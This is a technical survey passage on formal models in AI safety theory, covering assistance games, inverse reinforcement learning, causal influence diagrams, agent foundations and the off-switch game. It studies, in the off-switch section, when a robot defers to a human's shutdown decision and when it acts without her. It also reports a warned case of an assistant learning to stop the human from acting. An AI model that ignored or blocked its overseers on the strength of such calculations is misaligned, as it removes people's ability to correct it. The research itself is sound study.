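# Building AI safety theory on established formalisms, and inventing new ones

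## The question and the models it starts from

Theoretical AI safety research uses mathematics to work out how an AI system could act against the interests of the people it serves, and which designs would prevent that. This work needs a formalism, a mathematical model with fixed definitions in which researchers can state a problem and prove theorems about it. Some safety researchers extended formalisms that AI researchers already used. Others concluded that existing formalisms could not express the problem they cared about, and built new ones.

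Two bodies of work grew by extension. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a human and a robot earn the same reward but only the human knows what she wants. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) set out causal incentive analysis, which uses a graph of causes and effects to identify the variables an ideal decision-maker would benefit from knowing, responding to or controlling.

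The new objects come mostly from agent foundations, a research programme centred on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The programme seeks mathematics for idealised agents, including agents that are physically part of the world they reason about. It has produced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can call the same oracle; logical inductors, which assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements; and Cartesian frames, which are tables that pair an agent's options with its environment's.

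### The claim under test

The assistance-game paper appeared at NeurIPS and *Agent Incentives* at AAAI, two of the main AI conferences, possibly because reviewers there already knew the formalisms. Someone who teaches decision processes can check a theorem about assistance games without learning a new subject. A reviewer of a paper on logical inductors must first learn what its "traders" are and what counts as exploiting a market, and then decide whether the whole construction matters. If so, the new objects in agent foundations made its papers harder to review and therefore harder to publish at these conferences. A commenter on *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* wrote from inside the field that it has no shared foundations for communicating work and no shared standards for evaluating it, and that if researchers simply picked some now, they would probably pick wrong ones.

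The claim combines three questions that need different evidence. The first is what the extended theories inherited and what they added, which a reader can settle by comparing definitions. The second is whether the inheritance helped the theories gain acceptance. This is a causal question, and other things varied along with the formalism. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote from the University of California, Berkeley, and Everitt and colleagues from DeepMind, Oxford and Toronto, while most of the new mathematical objects came from MIRI, so the type of mathematics tends to vary with the institution. The third is whether the inheritance limited what the theories could describe. A borrowed model brings its assumptions with it, and a convenient assumption may rule out the failure that a safety researcher wants to study.

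Acceptance also comes in three kinds, and a theory can have one without the others. Publication in a main venue means that a conference or journal with a readership well beyond safety research published the work. Citation means that later papers mention it, perhaps only in a list of related work. Use means that people outside safety research apply its definitions or theorems to their own problems. Use is the hardest to achieve and the easiest to misjudge. For instance, *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies multi-agent influence diagrams, graphs that represent games, to the training of several learning systems at once. Those diagrams are older than causal incentive analysis, so the paper would count as use of the safety theorists' work only where it drew on something they had added.

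### The standard models, with one robot

Suppose a household robot brings its owner a hot drink each morning. She wants either tea or coffee, and her taste does not change. The robot gains 10 points for the right drink, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for asking her, because she is half asleep.

If the robot knows that she wants coffee, a Markov decision process (MDP) is enough to describe its task. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function *R* that assigns a number to each action in each state. Here the states record what is on the table, and "make coffee" leads to the state "coffee on the table", or now and then to a jammed machine. The name refers to the Markov property: the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and the earlier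 history makes no difference. A policy prescribes an action for every state. The best policy maximises expected total reward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the value of a state *s* under it satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *V*(*s*′) ],

where the sum runs over possible next states *s*′. The agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in.

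The robot that does not know her taste needs a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Her taste becomes a hidden part of the state, and the model adds a set of observations with their probabilities. Since the robot cannot observe her taste directly, it keeps a belief state, which gives a probability for each state the world might be in. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that she wants coffee, and watches her in the kitchen before its first day of service. She takes the tall mug nine times in ten if she wants coffee and three times in ten if she wants tea. Seeing her take the tall mug once raises the probability of coffee to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. A second sighting raises it to 90% and a third to just over 96%.

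At 75% certainty, serving coffee earns 5 points on average, while asking and then serving the right drink earns 9. At 90%, serving earns 8, so asking is still better. Above 95%, the robot should serve without asking. The robot needs no separate rule for curiosity. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) stresses that the model does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do both. The paper also explains that once the robot has computed its belief state properly, no further detail about past actions and observations would improve its decisions. A POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. The drawback is that there are infinitely many states, since a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

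Both models take the reward function as given, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers it from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning would infer that coffee is rewarding to her. But a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. The owner might love coffee, love the grinder's noise, or want to finish an open bag. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic that chooses a reward function separating the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from other policies. Standard linear programming can solve the resulting problem efficiently, but the heuristic settles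 the ambiguity by convention, so the robot may still infer the wrong reward and misjudge what its owner wants when the grinder breaks.

Causal models address a different question, which is what would happen if someone intervened to change something. Judea Pearl's structural causal model represents a system as variables, each determined by an equation from its direct causes and a random noise term. In the kitchen, the owner's taste depends on noise alone, and her choice of mug depends on her taste plus some noise. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose a visiting nephew sets out the tall mug. The mug no longer depends on her taste, so the robot's estimate should stay at 50%, whereas seeing her take the same mug would have moved it to 75%. Because the equations are usually unknown, the learner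 in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which but doesn't specify the functions, so many models fit one diagram.

An influence diagram adds choice to a graph. It has chance nodes for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices, and utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow into a decision marks what the agent knows when it decides. In the drinks problem, an arrow runs from "mug" to "drink served". A robot that cannot ask averages 6 points a morning if it sees one mug choice and serves the likelier drink, and 0 if it cannot see the mug choice, so the arrow adds 6 points. Arrows in an influence diagram need not be causal, but Everitt and colleagues require them to be and call the result a causal influence diagram. The models overlap a good deal. For example,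 *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws a one-step MDP as a causal influence diagram.

When more than one party chooses, the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose the robot makes tea or coffee while the owner fetches lemon or milk, they choose without conferring, and both like only tea with lemon or coffee with milk. Both pairings are equilibria, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. Some games have an equilibrium only when players choose at random. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for each to play heads or tails at random with equal probability.

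*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the same game to show a problem that the definition obscures. If both players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. Classical game theory avoids this loop by treating players as special objects, although real players are physical things like any other.

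That special status is called the Cartesian boundary, the assumption that an agent is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. Every model above makes this assumption. The drinks robot has probabilities about its owner's taste but none about its own circuits, and nothing that happens in the kitchen can change how it thinks. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this kind of agent with Alexei, a man playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. Its formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that considers every computable environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could never appear inside any of the worlds it considers.

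Emmy, their other character, lives inside the world she acts on. An embedded agent like her has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. A real household robot is embedded in this way. Steam from the kettle can damage its processor, and it cannot store a full model of a house that contains it. If the neighbours own an identical robot running the same software, its choice of drink is also evidence about theirs, which a POMDP has no natural way to express. These differences matter little for making tea and coffee, where a designer can draw a boundary between the robot and its environment. Agent foundations rests on the view that they matter for very capable systems.

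### How familiar, and how new

The line between old and new formalisms is less sharp than the claim implies, because these new ones draw on existing mathematics. Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool in game theory, to prove that reflective oracles exist. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to set prices, and presents its criterion as a weakening of the "no Dutch book" condition, a rule from the 1930s that a rational person's bets should never guarantee a loss. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) states that its frames are "exactly Chu spaces", a structure that mathematicians had already studied.

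The familiar models were once imports themselves. Kaelbling and colleagues described their paper as bringing techniques from operations research to bear on planning, and spent much of it explaining to AI readers what a POMDP is. Familiarity also depends on the reader. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that causal graphs are common in computer science but that economics has been slow to adopt them, so an economist might find causal incentive analysis as strange as a machine learning reviewer finds a Chu space. The two groups therefore differ in what is new about them. An assistance game is a new arrangement of known parts, whereas a reader has to be convinced that a logical inductor is worth having at all, and an old proof technique does little to help with that.

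### The works in order

The comparison covers about a quarter of a century. The main dates are these:

- 2001 and 2003: Daphne Koller and Brian Milch present multi-agent influence diagrams at the IJCAI conference, then publish the full article in an economics journal, as Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. They show how to split a large game into smaller ones and solve those in sequence.
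- 2015: Fallenstein and colleagues introduce reflective oracles.
- 2016: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the assistance game, and Garrabrant and colleagues the logical inductor.
- 2019: Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, draw the leading proposals for safe general AI in one notation so that readers can compare their assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant survey the problems of embedded agents.
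- 2020 and 2021: Garrabrant sets out Cartesian frames in a series of forum posts, and a paper for philosophers follows. *Agent Incentives* appears at AAAI. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, return to Koller and Milch's games.
- 2022: Kenton and colleagues propose a causal definition of what makes part of a system an agent.
- 2024: Jon Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent needs a causal model of its world to cope with changes in it. The paper wins an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at ICLR, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group, the research group behind much of the causal work.
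- 2025: *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a theory of learning among several agents on a relative of the reflective oracle, and proves that the new oracle exists.
- June 2026: *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.
- July 2026: *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with which human and assistant, learning as they go, approach at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the reward of the best joint policy in hindsight, and shows that no efficient method can guarantee a larger fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP coincide. In the same month *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) looks for strategies that a robot can compute while it works, because planning over belief states, the step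 inherited from POMDPs, remains too slow for that.

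## Assistance games built from inverse reinforcement learning and POMDPs

An assistance game between a human and a robot is a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ, *T*, Θ, *R*, *P*₀, γ⟩. A starting state from *S* and a reward parameter θ from Θ are drawn from a probability distribution *P*₀ that both players know. Only the human is told θ. At every step both players see the state *s*, the human picks an action from *A*ᴴ, the robot picks one from *A*ᴿ, and both receive the reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The transition function *T* then gives the probabilities of the next state. The robot does not observe the reward during play, so the human's actions are its main evidence about θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair maximises expected total reward, discounted by γ.

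For the drinks robot, θ is the owner's taste for tea or coffee, and *P*₀ gives each a probability of 50%. Almost every element has a precedent:

| Element | Role in the game | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, *T*, γ | World states, transitions, discounting | Markov decision processes |
| *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ | Separate actions for human and robot | Decentralised POMDPs, in which several agents see different things and share a reward |
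| One reward for both players | Neither can gain at the other's expense | Decentralised POMDPs |
| θ, unknown to the robot | The thing to infer | IRL, and earlier models of assistance |
| *P*₀, known to both | The robot's starting belief | POMDPs and Bayesian versions of IRL |
| A human who plans around the robot's learning | She can teach | Added in 2016 |

The last row is what Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan contributed. In the hidden-goal MDP, a 2014 model by Alan Fern and colleagues, an assistant also has to work out a user's private goal, but the user follows a fixed policy. IRL similarly treats the human as an expert who acts as if unobserved. When the human is a player, she can choose actions partly to inform the robot. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues credit both Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's with introducing assistance games.

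The shared reward also changes how the robot acts on what it learns. A robot that used IRL to copy its owner's reward function might decide that drinking coffee is good and drink some. In an assistance game, the robot shares its owner's reward, so it is rewarded only when its owner gets the coffee.

### When acting for oneself is a bad lesson

The 2016 paper proved that a human can be making a mistake when she demonstrates her preferences by doing what is best for her at that moment. Hadfield-Menell writes out the example behind the proof in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

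The human makes two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples when θ is below ½, two paperclips when it is above ½, and one of each only when it is exactly ½. A robot that knows this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼. Because it will get no more evidence, a theorem from Bayesian IRL lets it act as if θ equalled its mean. It then makes 90 staples, worth 67.5, rather than 50 of each, worth 50. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of either kind would be worth only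 45.

If she takes the robot's replies into account, she is choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips, with total values of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. The middle option is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so acting alone she would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 at first but ends with 51.

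The robot has no reason to change its replies when she behaves this way. It can now infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, which still favours staples, and it can still infer from one of each that θ is about ½. The teaching strategy and the robot's replies are therefore best responses to each other. The strategy of acting alone is not a best response to those replies, which proves the theorem.

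The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69 when she acts as though alone and about 69.3 when she teaches. The proof combines a best-response argument from game theory with Bayesian inference about rewards, and does not rely on POMDPs.

The 2016 paper's grid-navigation experiment, now mainly of historical interest, showed larger gains. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and moved by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to some point on the map, and the robot inferred the weights with a standard IRL algorithm. The human took either the most rewarding route or a teaching route, which gave up some reward to bring its features closer to those the robot would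 need to match. Across 500 random reward functions, the teaching route cut regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred weights instead of the true ones, from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. In the paper's illustration, the most rewarding route went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, whereas the teaching route visited both good areas.

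An algorithm that knew exactly how the robot would interpret its route played the human, so the experiment measured how much ideal teaching could help but did not test whether people teach that way. With 10 features, regret fell by almost three quarters while the error in the inferred weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot had learned enough to act well without learning the reward function accurately.

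### The coordinator reduction

The teaching route came from a heuristic, because finding the best pair of policies is hard. An assistance game is a kind of decentralised POMDP, and these are among the hardest known planning problems. Each agent has to track what the others believe, including what they believe about its own beliefs, and the known algorithms can take doubly exponential time.

An assistance game avoids this regress because only the human has private information, θ, and it never changes. This allowed the 2016 paper to use a method from control theory developed by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. The method introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which lists what to do for each possible θ. The human looks up her own θ and does what the rule prescribes.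 In the kitchen, the rule might be "take the tall mug if you want coffee and the short one if you want tea". The coordinator sees which mug she takes and updates its probabilities for θ. Under this rule, the robot knows which drink she wants after seeing her choose once, whereas in the earlier example it was only 75% sure.

The proof shows that the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair of policies. The coordinator can imitate any pair by working out what the human's policy would prescribe for every θ and turning the answers into a rule. The players can also imitate any coordinator, since they both see everything it sees and can run its calculations themselves.

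The coordinator is a single agent that cannot see part of the state, so it faces an ordinary POMDP whose state is the pair (*s*, θ). By a standard result, a POMDP agent can act optimally using only its belief state. The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so their beliefs are identical. An optimal robot policy therefore needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, and an optimal human policy only on those two and θ itself. Without the reduction, both policies might have to depend on the whole history of play.

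The reduction finds the best pair of policies, but it cannot ensure that the person follows hers. Hadfield-Menell proves that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of the best pair. In his example, the human demonstrates a route on a map without lava, where two routes are equally good, and the robot later chooses whether to enter a region that contains lava. If she picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about her feelings towards lava, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If they share a code in which one route means "avoid lava", the robot always chooses correctly. The opposite code works just as well, so if the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot always chooses wrongly. The 2016 paper acknowledged that programming both players is infeasible. The limitation comes from planning methods for decentralised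 POMDPs, which usually compute every agent's policy centrally and then distribute the policies.

### Cutting the cost of planning

The coordinator's problem is hard because it has so many actions to consider. If the human has |*A*ᴴ| actions and there are |Θ| possible rewards, there are |*A*ᴴ| to the power |Θ| decision rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's |*A*ᴿ| actions.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a cooking game. At each step, a human and a robot each prepare one ingredient or nothing, and only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients, each player has three actions, so three recipes give the coordinator 27 × 3 = 81 actions, and six recipes give it 2,187. Exact value iteration, the standard method that works backwards from the last step, took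 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 394.5 seconds for three, and ran out of memory at four.

Their remedy was to stop listing decision rules. During planning, the algorithm considers complete plans for the robot, and a plan σ fixes what the robot will do now and how it will continue after each possible human action. Given such a plan, a human who knows θ can simply work out which of her actions is best, and the planner can do the same calculation for her. It keeps that action and discards the rest:

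*V*(*s*; σ) = *R*(*s*) + γ max over *a*ᴴ of [ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ, *s*′) *V*(*s*′; the rest of σ after *a*ᴴ) ],

where *s* now includes θ. This resembles the equation for an MDP, except that the maximum is over the human's actions while the robot's plan stays fixed. The planner then chooses among |*A*ᴿ| actions instead of |*A*ᴴ| to the power |Θ| times |*A*ᴿ|. The best pair survives because the planner never throws away the human's best reply. With this change, three recipes took 0.11 seconds and six took 0.31. The authors could also replace the maximum with any model in which her action probabilities depend on the values of her actions, such as Boltzmann rationality, so the method does not require a perfectly rational human.

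This step depended completely on the coordinator reduction, since the new update modifies the one that POMDP solvers use. Malik and colleagues could therefore also add it to two existing approximate solvers. One was POMCP, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. With four recipes and four ingredients, the adapted POMCP earned an average of 0.63 out of 1, against 0.43 for the original, although results varied a lot between runs.

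The update removes the exponential dependence on the number of possible rewards, but a plan must still specify what to do after each action the human might take, so the number of plans grows rapidly with the number of human actions. Adding a third ingredient to the test problem increased the adapted exact method's running time from a fraction of a second to five seconds, while the unmodified method had not finished after two hours.

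Solving these games also showed how a human can teach a robot well. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. If she wants soup, she starts on the tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing for a turn, because preparing bread might confuse the robot. The robot infers that she wants a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. The optimal pair cooked the right meal every time, while a robot using IRL, paired with a human who acted as though alone, failed in up to half of the games.

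The result depends heavily on the human teaching the robot. Across the robots that Malik and colleagues trained, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she made random errors. When she did not teach, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and 40% for an error-prone one. A small pilot study suggested that people may teach robots in this way, but the researchers called it very preliminary.

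### A fixed human and a much larger game

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with a handful in the cooking games. In their version of the computer game Minecraft, a human builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, and a player has over 20,000 possible actions, most of them invalid at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. The researchers tested assistants on houses that had not appeared in training.

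They made the problem manageable by fixing the human's policy in advance and treating her as part of the environment, a different reduction from the coordinator's. Without some such step, the single-agent learning methods they tried would have had no stable environment to train in. Rohin Shah and colleagues had shown in 2020 that finding the assistant's best reply to a fixed human is an ordinary POMDP whose actions are the assistant's own, so there are no decision rules to list.

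This gives up much of what the 2016 paper added. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the earlier theory to justify a human policy that depends only on the state and the goal. But in the theorem as Hadfield-Menell states it in his thesis, the human's policy also depends on the robot's belief, which allows her to stop teaching once the robot has understood. With the human's policy fixed, the problem has essentially the same form as the 2014 hidden-goal MDP.

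Even so, PPO, a popular general-purpose learning algorithm, could barely solve it. PPO learns from the rewards it receives, and an assistant that does not know the blueprint places most of its blocks wrongly at first, so it learned to build almost nothing. The best PPO assistant contributed 7% of the house, and only after the researchers rewarded it for its own blocks alone and gave it extra training signals. They warned that rewarding only its own blocks no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could collect the reward itself.

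The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the human's goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network reads the history so far and predicts four things: a good next action, the value of the situation, the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house, and the human's next action. The search uses the last two predictions to simulate what might happen. AlphaZero didn't need them because the rules of Go and chess are known. The predicted house acts as a learned approximation of a POMDP belief state, and the paper compares the search to POMCP.

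AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 actions to place and break blocks instead of 200. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage came from how the network had learned. The researchers then retrained the assistant with a better human model, which combined imitation of recorded players with search, and compared it with two other assistants. One learned to predict human building actions, much as a code-completion tool predicts code, and built 2.3% of the house. The other went through further training to imitate an expert human assistant and built 2.9%. AssistanceZero built 26%.

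Real players also built houses with these assistants and rated their helpfulness out of 5. They gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. The study did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which assistance games are meant to replace, because it was judged hard to apply to single moves in Minecraft. The results support assistance games over imitation but leave the comparison with RLHF open.

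### Two ways around planning over beliefs

The two papers from July 2026 both try to avoid the computation that POMDP planning requires. The learning algorithms in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* do not use a POMDP. The paper's game consists of many short rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant replies, and both observe the reward. Her preference may change between rounds.

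Like Malik and colleagues' method, the algorithm uses the fact that a human who knows her preference can easily find her best action once the assistant's replies are fixed. It therefore only needs to search over the assistant's replies. It represents an assistant policy as a set of pairs, each consisting of a human action and the reply to it. For a given preference, the value of the set is the reward from its best pair. In the stationery example with θ at 0.49, the pair "one of each, then 50 of each" is worth 51 by itself, but it adds only about 4 to a set that already contains the pair leading to 92 staples. Mathematicians call this property of diminishing returns submodularity, and good approximation algorithms exist for it.

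To learn together without a central planner, the human runs an algorithm that rarely changes her policy, and the assistant runs one that adapts quickly when her policy changes. Over *T* rounds, their total shortfall against the guaranteed 63% of the best joint reward grows roughly as *T* to the power ¾, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing changes, the total shortfall grows only as the square root of *T*.

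The paper's hardness result for fractions above 63% holds even when one planner chooses for both players. The result applies to rounds with a single action and reply, so the difficulty of assistance games does not come merely from casting them as POMDPs. The paper leaves long interaction under one fixed preference as an open problem. A belief state is most useful in that setting, because evidence about the human's wishes builds up from step to step.

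*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* keeps the belief state and removes most of the planning. It uses QMDP, a shortcut from the POMDP literature that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, and identifies games in which this assumption is true. In its example, a human and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the human places the third, and the robot places the last. The goal is to have either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

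Suppose that she wants both blocks at the side, and the robot gives this goal a probability of 25%. She places her block at the side. A robot using IRL reasons that this was the only correct move for her goal and one of two correct moves for the other goal, so it raises the probability to 40%. Because this is still below half, the robot puts the last block on top. Had she placed her block on top instead, the robot would have put the last one at the side. The robot therefore builds the wrong shape whatever she does, even if it assumes that she is more rational.

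A robot that expects her to teach also considers the moves she didn't make. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have placed a block on top, which fits only that shape, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants both blocks there. In the limit where the human makes no errors, the robot becomes certain after one move. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own distinguishing actions and using them doesn't reduce the human's reward. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

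The stationery example falls outside this class of games. The human has three actions to convey infinitely many possible values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 the informative action lowers her reward by 0.02. In such games, the robot is still somewhat uncertain about θ after the first move, and if play continues it has to plan with the belief state from the coordinator reduction.

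## The Boltzmann-rational model of human choice

A robot that learns from a person's behaviour needs an assumption about how her preferences produce that behaviour. The simplest is that she always does what is best. The usual alternative is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, under which she makes mistakes but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. In state *s* she takes action *a* with probability

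*P*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*′)),

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking *a* and acting as well as possible afterwards, and the sum runs over all her available actions. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to never making a mistake.

Suppose coffee is worth one point more than tea to the drinks robot's owner. She picks coffee 52.5% of the time if β is 0.1, 73% if β is 1, and 99.3% if β is 5. A gap of five points at β = 1 also gives 99.3%, because the formula depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she is careful with a mild preference or careless with a strong one.

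### From choice theory to assistance games

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the formula to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice and to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on IRL. Luce proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. The formula meets this condition, since the odds of coffee against tea depend only on the values of coffee and tea. This can give strange results. An owner who is indifferent between the two drinks picks each half the time, but if someone puts a second, identical tin of coffee on the shelf, the formula counts it as a third option and predicts coffee two times in three.

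Ng and Russell's version of IRL assumed optimal behaviour, so a single mistake contradicts it. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann formula in a Bayesian version of IRL. A year later Ziebart and colleagues applied it to whole sequences of actions in maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that a person pursues reward but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that this approach has mostly replaced the earlier ones. RLHF also relies on the formula. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that the standard method assumes people are more likely to prefer an answer the more its reward exceeds the other answer's, with one fixed β for all comparisons.

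Papers on assistance games differ in how they model the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left β out of the game's definition, and the human in their optimal pair of policies makes no mistakes. They treated the noisy versions of IRL as the robot's best response to one of many possible human policies. Malik and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, and Laidlaw and colleagues based their model of a human Minecraft player partly on recordings of real players.

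### The off-switch game

Noise matters a great deal when the robot has to decide whether to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a very small assistance game. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

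Let π(*U*) be the probability that she lets it go ahead. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when *U* is positive. Waiting then keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero, so Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. Suppose the drinks robot is 75% sure that its owner wants coffee. Pouring coffee is worth 10 points if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Pouring without waiting earns 5 points on average, and waiting earns 7.5 because she stops the robot when she wants tea.

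The gain arises because her decision depends on *U*. If lightning hit the switch with some fixed probability, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Suppose she chooses noisily. She makes the right decision with probability *q* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10β)), and waiting is worth 10*q* − 2.5 points. This exceeds 5 only if *q* is above 75%, which requires β above about 0.11. At β = 0.2 she is right 88% of the time, waiting is worth 6.3 points, and the robot waits. At β = 0.1 she is right 73% of the time, waiting is worth 4.8, and the robot pours the coffee without asking. Because the gain and loss are the same size here, the robot waits exactly when she is more likely to be right than it is.

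Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also solved the case in which the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her decision responds to what the action is worth, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, which grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is certain about *U* gets no benefit from her knowledge, so it waits only for a perfectly rational human. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

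Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Across the levels of uncertainty tested, the robot created the most value for the human when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Adding extra uncertainty to encourage deference reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered both the normal distribution and the Boltzmann formula unrealistic, and solved the game without them. The robot needs only five numbers: the probability that its action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the probability that its owner decides correctly in each case. Waiting for her decision is better than acting when the expected harm she would prevent exceeds the expected benefit she would block. This result also covers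 people whose choices no value of β describes. In the coffee example, an owner who refuses every proposal prevents 2.5 points of harm and blocks 7.5 points of benefit, so the robot does better by ignoring her.

Deference therefore depends on what the robot believes about the human's reliability. If her decisions are almost always right but the robot believes she is right only 70% of the time, it pours the coffee without asking and loses about 2.5 points on average.

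### When mistakes have a direction

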